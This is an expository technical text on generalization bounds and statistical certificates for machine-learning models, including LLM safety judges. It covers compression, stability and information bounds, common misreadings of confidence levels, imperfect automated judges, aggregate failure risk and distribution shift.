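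Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with unit tests. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived bounds for a model with 4 billion parameters. The model samples its answers at random, so it can get the same problem right once and wrong the next time. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding noise from a fixed distribution to the model's score for each possible token and choosing the token with the highest total. If the noise is treated as part of the data, each answer is fully determined by the model, the problem and the noise, so the usual proof works.

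Applying LoRA directly gave files that were too large. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a LoRA model as a teacher, then trained a much simpler student to imitate it. The student used TinyLoRA, which learns a few numbers for each weight matrix and spreads them over the matrix in a fixed way. The student had 3,984 trainable numbers, which they rounded to five levels. The bound penalizes only the size of the student's file, not the computation used to produce it. The student files were between 3,426 and 7,987 bits.

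In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. For mathematics, the file had 7,726 bits and the training set had 456,285 problems. The penalty lowered the guarantee by about 8.6 points, and estimating the accuracy from 4,096 of the problems lowered it by another 2.2. A developer who instead held those 4,096 problems out of training would lose less than 1% of the data and could guarantee an accuracy within 1.9 points of the measured one. All four training sets had more than 400,000 examples, so compression had no practical advantage as a certificate in any of the domains.

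### Certifying a safety judge

Labelled safety data are scarcer than mathematics problems, so a method that trains and certifies on the same examples is more useful for safety. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applied compression bounds to judges, language models that decide whether another model's output is safe. The paper adapted five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four labelled datasets.

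Their shortest files come from a version of TinyLoRA that learns one number per layer. Llama Guard 3 8B, one of the five judges, has 32 layers. Storing each number rounded to −1, 0 or 1 takes 2 bits, or 64 bits in all. The recipient also needs a scale to turn these values back into weights. One 16-bit scale per layer would add 512 bits, but Lamb and colleagues' variant, LoRA-GT, uses a single scale for the whole model, which brings the total to 80 bits. Recording the random seed and the choice of settings adds a few more bits, and even a choice among a thousand settings would add only ten.

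Suppose a judge with an 80-bit adaptation misclassifies 10% of the certifying examples. With its length in front, the file has 91 bits, for a penalty of 63.1. With 792 examples, the size of the smallest collection, and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side of the kl bound is

(63.1 + 7.0) / 792 = 0.0885,

which gives a risk of at most 27%. With 300,567 examples, the size of the largest, the same judge has a bound of 10.7%. If the 792 examples had been a separate held-out test, the bound would have been about 12%.

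The table shows the actual results, with ranges over the five judges.

| Collection | Certifying examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

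Ordinary LoRA had the lowest test errors, but its certificates were vacuous in every case. Its files took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, and even the smallest had more than two bits per example, enough to list all the labels. The length of the adaptation file mattered much more to the certificates than the size of the judge. When Lamb and colleagues ranked five kinds of adaptation by file length, the order matched the ranking by certificate in 39 of 40 comparisons.

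Rounding to fewer bits shortens the file but introduces more error, so the shortest file doesn't always give the best certificate. Rounding to 2 bits gave the best certificates on average for the two small collections. On the two large ones, each extra bit in the file loosens the certificate so little that rounding to 4 bits did better.

Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label (1 or 0). This score matters to a company that blocks an output only when the judge is sufficiently confident. The certificates ranged from 0.129 to 0.160 on BeaverTails and from 0.307 to 0.337 on Egida. A judge that answered 50% every time would score 0.25 without any data, so by that standard the Egida certificates for the Brier score are vacuous.

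Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from compression as generally slight, which is fair for most of the judges on BeaverTails. On Egida, though, the compressed judges made between 1.3 and 2 times as many errors as the LoRA judges. A company that used a compressed judge to get a certificate would be accepting lower accuracy, when a test set can give a tighter certificate for the more accurate LoRA judge. The 4-billion-parameter judge with ordinary LoRA misclassified 8.7% of Egida's 196 test examples. Lamb and colleagues report the best of six LoRA settings, so a valid test-set bound has to use δ/6, which gives an upper bound of about 15% on the error rate. The bound for the compressed version of the same judge is 36%, even with four times as many examples.

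Their own comparison supports this. On Egida and OpenAI Moderation, a bound from held-out data became tighter than the compression bound once they set aside about 10% of the examples. On Aegis about 1% was enough, and on BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within three points of each other. Compression has the advantage only when a developer can spare almost no examples for testing, perhaps fewer than 80 out of 792. But even before anyone collects more data, compression gives a reason to expect that a simple adaptation will generalize, which a test does not.

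The certificates hold only if the certifying examples were not used in training the original judges. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of any overlap, but the collections are public and the judges' developers do not necessarily disclose all their training data.

A certificate also covers only one source of outputs. Lamb and colleagues state that changing the model that generates the responses, its sampling settings, its system prompt or the mix of user prompts makes the certificate invalid. A certificate does cover jailbreak attempts if they come from the same distribution as those in the sample. Egida consists of jailbreak attempts, but its responses come from a mixture of ten models, and the certificate for the mixture does not apply to any one of them. The BeaverTails certificates apply to responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. A company with a different chatbot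 would need to label a new sample of its own outputs. If it kept the judge unchanged, that sample would be an ordinary held-out test, with no penalty for the length of the file.

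## Bounds from stability and from information

The rectangle filter in the previous section had a small error bound because only four examples determined it. Most training algorithms use every example, but the model they produce may depend only slightly on each one. Stability bounds depend on how much the model changes when one example changes, and information bounds depend on how much information the model contains about the whole training set. Neither kind depends on the number of models the algorithm could have chosen.

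Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, bound the gap between risk and empirical risk only for the model that the algorithm returns, whereas uniform convergence bounds it for every model in the class. The idea goes back to work in the 1970s on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each new input the label of the closest training example. These classifiers have infinite VC dimension, so VC theory gives no bound. But removing one of n examples can change the answer on a new input only if that example was the closest, which has probability 1/n.

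### Uniform stability

An algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter β if replacing any one example, in any training set, changes the model's loss on every possible input by at most β. Bousquet and Elisseeff define stability by removing an example instead of replacing it, which gives a β at least half as large. The formulas below use replacement and a loss between 0 and 1.

To see why stability limits overfitting, suppose we train one model on a sample that includes an example z, and a second on the same sample with z replaced by a fresh example. Their losses on z differ by at most β, and z is a new input for the second model. Averaged over samples, the loss on a training example is therefore within β of the loss on a new one, so the average gap between risk and empirical risk is at most β.

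That guarantee holds in expectation, which is weaker than a certificate for a particular trained model. An algorithm can have an average gap of 1 point if it generalizes perfectly on 49 training sets out of 50 and has a gap of 50 points on the other. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel, so the average is zero if half of all training sets give a gap of +20 points and half give −20. A developer with only one training set needs a bound that holds with high probability.

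Bousquet and Elisseeff proved such a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ empirical risk + β + (2nβ + 1) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Replacing one example changes the gap by at most 2β + 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to any quantity that no single example affects much, then implies that the gap is likely to be close to its average. If β is zero, the algorithm ignores its data and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed model.

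The theorem does not work directly for error rates. A 0-1 loss can change only by 0 or 1, so β is 1 unless the algorithm's errors never depend on the training data. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore consider classifiers that produce a score and use a loss that also counts correct answers close to the cutoff as partial errors. This loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so any upper bound on it also applies to the error rate.

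### Regularized regression

Suppose the company wants to predict a harm score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no label. Each output is a vector x of length at most 1, and the prediction is w·x, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the average absolute error plus a penalty of λ times the squared length of w. The penalty makes the algorithm stable because it keeps any single example from pulling w far. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem for this kind of problem gives

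β ≤ 1/(λn),

whatever the number of dimensions. With 10,000 examples, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β is at most 0.001, and the average error on new outputs is at most 0.26 above the training error. Raising λ to 1 reduces this margin to 0.037, but it also limits the length of w to 0.5, so the model can never predict a score above 0.5. Lowering λ to 0.01 raises the margin to 2.47, which is vacuous.

The last case matters because theory recommends a λ of about 1/√n, which is 0.01 here, to balance fit against stability. Then β is about 1/√n, and the 2002 bound stays near 2.45 however many examples the company collects. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, largely solved this problem. They proved that the gap is at most

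c ( β ln n · ln(n/δ) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) )

for some constant c. With β near 1/√n, this shrinks almost as fast as the bound for a fixed model. They left c unspecified, so the formula gives a rate but not a certificate.

In 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed the remaining dependence on ln n from the stability term and gave explicit constants. Their result implies that, for any p ≥ 2 chosen in advance, the gap is at most

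δ^(−1/p) · ( 33pβ + √(2p/n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million examples and λ = 0.001, β is again 0.001, and setting p = 3 gives a margin of 0.28, compared with 2.45 from the 2002 bound. For the model with 10,000 examples and λ = 0.1, the older bound is still tighter, at 0.26 compared with about a third. A held-out set of 10,000 examples, 1% of the million, would give a margin of 0.012.

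Better proofs could reduce the constants but not much else. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) constructs a stable algorithm whose gap reaches the order of β ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) also removes the ln n factor and proves that the result is optimal in the worst case. Dewasurendra's algorithm is artificial, and its number of features grows exponentially with n. A particular algorithm may therefore have a smaller gap, but proving this would require using some property of that algorithm besides β.

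### How long gradient descent stays stable

The regression result applies to the exact minimiser of a penalised loss, but developers usually run stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for a limited number of steps. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) proved that SGD is stable if the steps are few or small enough.

They imagine running SGD on two training sets that differ in one example, using the same random order for both. Let L be the most that the loss can change per unit change in the weights. At each step, the two runs use different examples with probability 1/n, which moves their weights apart by at most 2L times the step size. At every other step they use the same example. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the steps are not too large, such a step never moves the weights further apart. Adding up the steps gives

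β ≤ (2L²/n) × (the sum of the step sizes).

With 10,000 examples, L = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, β is at most 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten. After fifty passes the bound reaches 1 and is vacuous. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount μ everywhere, each step pulls the two runs together, so β is at most 2L²/(μn) however long training lasts.

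The loss of a neural network is not convex, so even a step on the same example can push the runs apart. If s limits how fast the gradient changes, a step of size α can multiply the distance by 1 + αs. With α = 0.01 and s = 10, a hundred steps could multiply it by nearly 14,000. To avoid this, Hardt and colleagues require step t to be no larger than c/t for some constant c. They also use the fact that SGD typically takes many steps before it meets the example that differs, by which time the steps are small. After T steps, ignoring constants,

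β ≤ T^(sc/(sc+1)) / n.

With 50,000 examples, L = 1, s = 10 and c = 1, the exact formula gives 0.44 after one pass, 0.82 after two and more than 1 after three. By then the steps are smaller than 0.00001, so training has almost stopped.

Hardt and colleagues also show that weight decay, gradient clipping and dropout, three common training techniques, improve their bounds, which may help explain why these techniques reduce overfitting. But β has to hold for every training set, including the randomly labeled one that the CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues fitted perfectly. The gap between training and test error there was 90 points, so the β for that network's error rate must be at least about 0.9, even when it is trained on true labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, also warns that uniform stability can be too strong a condition for large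 non-convex models.

A developer cannot measure β by retraining on a few altered data sets, because that shows only how unstable the algorithm is on those sets. Weaker definitions of stability, which average over data sets, may suit neural networks better. Feldman and Vondrák point out that most of them limit only the average gap or its variance.

### Information between the data and the model

Information bounds also depend on the data distribution, so they can in principle differ between true labels and random ones. The mutual information I(W;S) between the trained model W and its training set S measures how much information each gives about the other. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent, and it is zero when the algorithm ignores its data.

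Daniel Russo and James Zou first used mutual information in this way, to study the bias that arises when analysts choose what to report after seeing the data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended their result to infinite hypothesis classes:

|average gap| ≤ √( 2σ² I(W;S) / n ).

Here σ measures how widely the loss varies, and is at most 1/2 for a loss between 0 and 1. If a model trained on 10,000 examples carries 100 nats of information about them (about 144 bits), the average gap is at most 7.1 points. A 100-bit program can carry at most 69.3 nats, so its average gap is at most 5.9 points, close to the 6.0-point bound from uniform convergence in the first section.

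This bound, too, holds only in expectation. Xu and Raginsky give a high-probability version, but it replaces I(W;S) with roughly I(W;S)/δ. In the example with 100 nats, the 7.1 points become 63 points at 95% confidence. For a developer who keeps the best of 1,000 models, dividing δ by 1,000 makes the high-probability version vacuous but only slightly loosens a bound that depends on ln(1/δ).

I(W;S) is also hard to know, because it depends on the unknown data distribution and on what the algorithm would do with every other training set. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) shows that it equals the average PAC-Bayes penalty under the best possible prior, which a developer cannot construct without knowing the distribution. Theorists can still bound the information for algorithms that add noise. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic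 Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, note that this approach has produced non-vacuous bounds for deep networks trained with a version of SGD that adds noise at each step.

### Conditional mutual information

Without added noise, the mutual information can be infinite. Suppose a filter flags every output that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring unsafe example in its training set. The cutoff then equals one of the training scores. If scores are real numbers, the cutoff carries infinitely many digits of information about the data, so the bound is infinite. Yet thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 and are among the easiest classes to learn.

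Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, solved this by measuring information about how the training set was selected. Their setup has n pairs of examples, and a coin toss decides which member of each pair goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much someone who can see all the pairs learns about the coin tosses from the trained model. Each pair contributes at most one bit, so CMI is always finite. The average gap is at most √(2·CMI/n), and if the model always fits its training data perfectly, the average risk is at most 3·CMI/n.

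They also show that several other guarantees imply a low CMI, including a small VC dimension, a short compression scheme and differential privacy (a limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output). If k examples determine the model, CMI is at most k ln(2n). For the rectangle filter, with k = 4 and n = 10,000, that is 39.6 nats, and the average risk is at most 1.2%. The compression bound for the same filter was 0.37% with 95% confidence. A developer could use Markov's inequality to turn the 1.2% average into a bound at the same confidence, but that bound is much weaker, at 24%.

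### Simple problems where information bounds fail

CMI fixes the bound for thresholds, but the bound can still be far too large for gradient descent. The evidence comes from stochastic convex optimization, where the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights. Stability bounds prove that gradient descent with suitable settings learns these problems from a number of examples that does not depend on the number of weights, if the size of the weights and the slope of the loss are limited.

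Haghifam and colleagues constructed a problem of this kind in which information bounds fail. Each example is a random string of bits, so long that many positions are 0 in every training example by chance. Gradient descent sets the weights at those positions to recognisable values. Given one training example and one unused example, an observer can tell which is which, because the unused one almost certainly has a 1 at one of those positions. CMI is therefore close to its maximum, so the bound stays constant as n grows. But all the weights are tiny, so they hardly affect the loss, and the true gap shrinks like 1/√n.

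Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not help, because noise small enough to preserve the model's performance is too small to hide the training data. Haghifam and colleagues show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same problem, though bounds that use Gaussian noise have worked for real networks.

Two later papers show that using a different algorithm would not avoid the problem. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, studied the loss ‖w − z‖², where learning means estimating the average of vectors z. For any algorithm that learns this well from a fixed number of examples, there is a distribution on which the mutual information grows with the dimension. The bound therefore becomes vacuous in high dimensions, even though uniform convergence easily gives a useful bound for the same problem.

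Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues proved a similar result for CMI in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024). They constructed a problem in which any algorithm that gets within ε of the lowest possible risk has a CMI of order 1/ε² on some distribution. The best algorithms need only about 1/ε² examples, so their CMI divided by n does not shrink as ε falls, and the bound never becomes small. They also showed that when an algorithm learns this problem from that few examples, an observer can identify a constant fraction of them. A model can therefore memorize much of its training data and still generalize well.

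These results apply to the usual ways of measuring information. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) derives bounds that avoid the known counterexamples. It applies a random projection to the model, rounds the result, and measures the CMI of this compressed version instead of the original.

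## Common misreadings of a valid bound

A bound can mislead readers even when it is valid and small enough to be useful, because many will take it for a stronger claim. Suppose the company runs its finished filter once on 299 held-out outputs, finds no mistakes, and certifies a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The certificate is sound if the outputs are independent, nobody used them to choose the filter, and traffic after release follows the same distribution.

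### What the 95% describes

"95% confidence" means that a filter with a risk above 1% would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a filter that passed has a 95% probability of having a risk below 1%. The share of certified filters that are bad also depends on how many bad filters take the test. Suppose 1,000 filters take it, of which 950 have a risk just above 1% and 50 never make a mistake. About 47 of the bad filters pass by luck, along with all 50 good ones, so nearly half of the certificates are false. The theorem still holds, because only about 47 of the 1,000 tests gave a false result.

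*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) uses the name "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for the belief that a procedure's stated probability applies to the particular interval it produced. One of its examples is Masson and Loftus's claim that, when nothing else is known, there is "a 95 % probability that the obtained confidence interval includes the population mean". Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, had considered whether the stated probability applies to an interval already computed, and answered "obviously in the negative". Morey and colleagues illustrate the point with a deliberately silly procedure that takes two measurements and returns an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure, but anyone who sees the interval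 knows for certain whether it contains the true value.

The error is common even among people with statistical training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statistics teachers, and found widespread misunderstandings in every group.

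The misreading sometimes gives the right number. An observer who thought every risk from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test would afterwards put the probability of a risk above 1% at 4.9%. But that probability also depends on the observer's prior belief, and someone who knew that 950 of the 1,000 filters were bad should arrive at a very different one.

The certificate also does not mean that the filter has a 95% chance of never failing. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a guarantee with an error tolerance and a confidence parameter is weaker than a guarantee of no failures, even one that holds only with a stated probability.

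### Averages over inputs and groups

A risk of 1% is an average over all traffic. A fixed filter always gives the same answer to the same output, so if each output has one correct label, the filter is wrong every time on the outputs that make up that 1%. Those outputs might all be in one language or about one subject.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. In general, if the overall failure rate is at most ε, the rate within a group that makes up a fraction g of the traffic is at most ε/g. If the certified overall rate is at most 1%, that limit is 10% for a group that makes up a tenth of the traffic and 100% for a group that makes up a hundredth.

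To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least a hundredth of the traffic, the company could certify an overall rate of 0.01%. That takes about 30,000 clean outputs instead of 299. Barber and colleagues studied the equivalent problem for prediction intervals and proved that no method can do substantially better if it has to work for every distribution and every group of that size. A guarantee for each individual input is harder still, because the intervals would need infinite average length if inputs vary continuously. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average or median outcome at a given input.

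A company can do better by naming the groups in advance. For five groups, it needs about 460 clean outputs from each to guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% in all of them at once. For larger collections of groups, Barber and colleagues found that the number of outputs needed depends on the collection's VC dimension.

The warning matters most where rare failures are severe. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of ways to verify control systems, notes that a PAC-style guarantee covers only most possible cases, so it cannot rule out rare but critical violations.

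### Measured loss and actual harm

The 0-1 loss gives every mistake the same weight, but safety engineers assess both the likelihood and the severity of each harm (Dietterich, 2025, *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, conference talk). *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) likewise defines safety in terms of harm as well as uncertainty, and argues that minimising average loss is not always sufficient.

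If each of the 30 mistakes the filter made in labelling 10,000 outputs did one unit of harm, the average harm in the sample was 0.003 units per output. A rarer kind of mistake, absent from the sample, might do a million units. The rule of three limits the rate of the rarer mistake to 0.03%, so its expected harm could be as high as 300 units per output, 100,000 times the observed average. Lowering the limit on expected harm to 0.003 units would take a billion outputs without such a mistake.

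The labels may also be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average across ten widely used datasets. If 3.3% of labels are wrong and a model disagrees with the labels 1% of the time, its true error rate could be as high as 4.3%, because it may have given the same wrong answer as every incorrect label.

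Wrong labels can also make a model look worse than it is, which tempts people to dismiss its remaining mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and found that 30 were badly written or mislabelled. That 10% was higher than the error rate developers reported for leading models at the time. After they cleaned up 15 benchmarks, genuine failures remained, and on most of the benchmarks no model they tested scored 100%.

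### What an imperfect judge can certify

When automated judges supply the labels, the measured failure rate depends on which judge is used. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses to attacks on two Llama models. Human reviewers counted 4.2% of the attacks on one model and 5.0% on the other as successful, while the automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

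An automated judge can flag roughly the right number of harmful responses and still misclassify many of them. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 responses, close to the 48 that human reviewers labelled harmful, but it missed 35 of those 48 and flagged 45 others. On another model's responses, the misses and false flags might not cancel out, and the total could be much less accurate.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct for a judge's errors. Let TPR be the fraction of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR the fraction of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. A model whose true failure rate is α will have a fraction

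FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

of its outputs flagged. To certify a failure rate below α, the company has to show that the judge flags less than this fraction. It also has to estimate TPR and FPR from a sample that people have labelled, and allow for the uncertainty in both.

*SARSteer* (2025) checked a language-model judge against human labels on 500 responses. The judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe responses but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, giving a true positive rate of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 13.7%. At these rates, it would flag 14.5% of the outputs of a model that fails 1% of the time, compared with 13.7% for a model that never fails. This 0.8-point difference is smaller than the 1.9-point standard error of a false positive rate estimated from 314 responses. With Feng and colleagues' correction at 95% confidence, a flawless model that the judge flagged 13.7% of the time could be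 certified only as having a failure rate below about 3.6%, however many outputs the judge labelled.

Certifying a 1% failure rate with this judge would take about 4,400 human-labelled safe outputs just to estimate the FPR accurately enough. Without the judge, 299 human-labelled outputs from a flawless model would suffice. Feng and colleagues prove that using the judge beats relying on the human labels alone only if its TPR is high enough and its FPR low enough, and the requirement becomes stricter as the model's failure rate falls. Fewer human labels may be needed if reliable limits on the judge's error rates are known in advance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops an estimator that uses such limits.

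Feng and colleagues note that a certificate inherits any bias in the human labels. They warn practitioners not to rely too heavily on statistical certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

### The certified model and the deployed one

Suppose the company certifies its filter, then rounds the weights to four bits each to save memory. The certificate does not cover the rounded filter, even if both versions have almost the same accuracy on a benchmark.

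Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, rounded the weights of Teuken-7B, a language model, in this way and tested it on 1,838 questions about everyday physics. Accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%, but about 89 answers (4.84%) changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, had found such "flips" across several compression methods. If rounding changed the same share of answers from the company's filter, the valid limit on the rounded filter's risk would be nearly 6%, the certified 1% plus the 4.84% rate of disagreement.

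A model's next-token probabilities can change far more than its most likely answers. In the same experiment, 56% of the original model's next-token probability moved to other tokens. A certificate for the most likely answer may therefore be a poor guide to a product that samples from those probabilities.

A customer may not know that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 produced output distributions that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

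Published bounds often apply to altered versions of trained models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave a bound for a compressed network with random noise in its weights, not for the original network.

### Failure rates and the chance of any failure

A risk of 1% per output is not a 1% chance of failure over the life of the product. If failures are independent and each output has a probability p of causing one, the chance of at least one failure in N outputs is

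1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each output has a 1% chance of failure and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63% for 100 outputs and 99.3% for 500. If failures are not independent, the chance may be lower, but it is never more than the number of outputs times the failure probability per output.

Combining this formula with the test-set bound shows that, after n clean tests, the 95% confidence limit on the chance of any failure in the next N outputs is 1 − 0.05^(N/n). If N equals n, the limit is 95%. With the company's 299 clean outputs, the limit stays below 3% only for the next three outputs.

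In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the chance of at least one failure across n queries. They compute it as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i elicits harm, which varies between queries. They note that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A model can therefore pass its evaluation and fail soon after release, even if the kind of queries it receives doesn't change.

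Robotics has a similar gap between the error rates researchers study and those safety requires. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, examined methods that predict a region within which a nearby person or car will stay. Almost all existing work allowed a probability of at least 0.001 that the prediction would be wrong. The paper's symbol for this probability is δ, but it corresponds to the error tolerance, ε, in a PAC bound. A car that relied on 100 predictions a day, each with a 0.001 probability of being wrong, would have a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong prediction every day.

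Cheng and colleagues argue that safety-critical uses need the probability of a wrong prediction to be below 10⁻⁸. At that rate, the car would have a 0.04% chance of making a wrong prediction in a year, but a fleet of a million cars would still make about 365. They tested current methods on recordings of human drivers and on synthetic data, and found that these relied on inaccurate assumptions about human behaviour, needed infeasible amounts of data, or both.

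The unit in which a risk is measured matters as much as the number. Dietterich gives one death in 10⁸ hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a truck on a freeway. If the driving system makes ten decisions a second and any wrong decision would be fatal, it can make only one wrong decision in 3.6 trillion to stay within that limit.

### Tight bounds, explanations and different losses

A tight bound can show that a model generalizes without explaining why. This is easy to miss with PAC-Bayes bounds because they look like theories of learning. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) obtained an error bound of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 with a prior fixed in advance, and 16.6% with a prior trained on part of the data. They consider the looser bound more informative about why networks generalize, because computing a bound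 with a trained prior is little more than testing that prior on held-out data.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) proved in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that, for most common PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the prior spreads its probability over models with different levels of empirical risk. In one of their examples, the prior gives equal weight to two models, one with no errors on 500 examples and one that is wrong half the time. The resulting guarantee is 6.2%, far below the prior's average error of 25%. The guarantee is this low only because the prior gave substantial weight to a good model, and the bound does not explain where such a prior came from.

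Readers can also go wrong by comparing bounds on different losses. With priors centred on random starting weights, the certificates are 16.1% for binary MNIST and 21.65% for ten-digit MNIST. The second is arguably the stronger result, although it is higher, because guessing gives an error of 50% on the binary task and 90% on the ten-digit one.

A network's error rate depends on the loss used to measure it. The compressed ImageNet network from 2018 gave the correct category as its top answer for 65% of the training images and included it among its top five for 87%, so its training error was 35% under the top-1 loss and 13% under the top-5 loss. A bound on top-5 error can therefore look much tighter than one on top-1 error without any improvement in the network.

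## When deployment differs from the sample

Every bound so far assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed, and that the model will run on the same distribution. In deployment, the inputs may come from a different distribution, for example if a company tests its filter on English conversations and then launches it in Brazil. The certified failure rate can then be wrong. Failures may also depend on one another, for example if a thousand copies of a model all receive the same faulty update. Dependence makes a sample less informative than its size suggests, and lets many failures happen at once even when the average rate is right.

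### How far a failure rate can rise

Dietterich warns that if a system is used mostly on inputs that the training data cover poorly, its error can be arbitrarily large. We can bound the error if we know how much more common each input might become in deployment.

Suppose the company's filter labels a million independent outputs correctly. By the rule of three, its risk on that traffic is at most 3 in a million. Let the density ratio w(x) be how many times more common output x is in deployment than in the test. If w(x) never exceeds B, and the right label for each output stays the same, then

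deployment risk ≤ B × test risk.

With B = 1,000, the limit rises to 3 in a thousand, and the actual failure rate can reach it. Suppose outputs about one medicine make up 1 in 100,000 of the tested traffic, so the test contained only about ten of them. The filter could fail on 30% of these outputs and still have a risk of 3 in a million. If a news story then raises their share to 1 in 100, the overall failure rate becomes 30% of 1%, or 3 in a thousand.

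The ratio is infinite for inputs that could not have occurred in the test. If they make up 1% of the new traffic, the filter might fail on all of them, so no valid limit can be below 1%. Engineers usually deal with this by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and collecting data from every part of it. Dietterich points out that general-purpose AI has no such domain, except in narrow applications.

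### Reweighting the sample

Covariate shift changes how common each input is but not its correct label. Under covariate shift, the company can estimate its deployment risk from the old labelled sample by multiplying each example's loss by w(x) and averaging the results. This method, called importance weighting, uses the same arithmetic as importance sampling but corrects for a change in the inputs instead of a change in the model.

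Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose Portuguese makes up 1% of a sample of 10,000 outputs and 50% of the new traffic. The 100 Portuguese outputs each get a weight of 50, and the other 9,900 get about 0.5. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 396. If errors are rare and equally common in both languages, the estimate is about as precise as one from 396 labelled outputs of the new traffic. If the filter made no errors, the estimate is zero, but the worst-case limit is 50 × 0.03%, or 1.5%.

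The company also has to know the weights. It can count languages, but it can't count how often a particular paragraph occurs, because almost every paragraph is unique.

### A bound that uses unlabelled data

Unlabelled outputs from the new market provide some further information. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source distribution, which supplies the labelled examples, and a target distribution, where the model will run. For every filter h in a class H, they prove that

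target risk(h) ≤ source risk(h) + divergence + λ.

- The divergence compares how often two filters disagree on source outputs and on target outputs. It is the largest difference for any pair of filters in H.
- λ is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of source risk and target risk that any single filter in H achieves.

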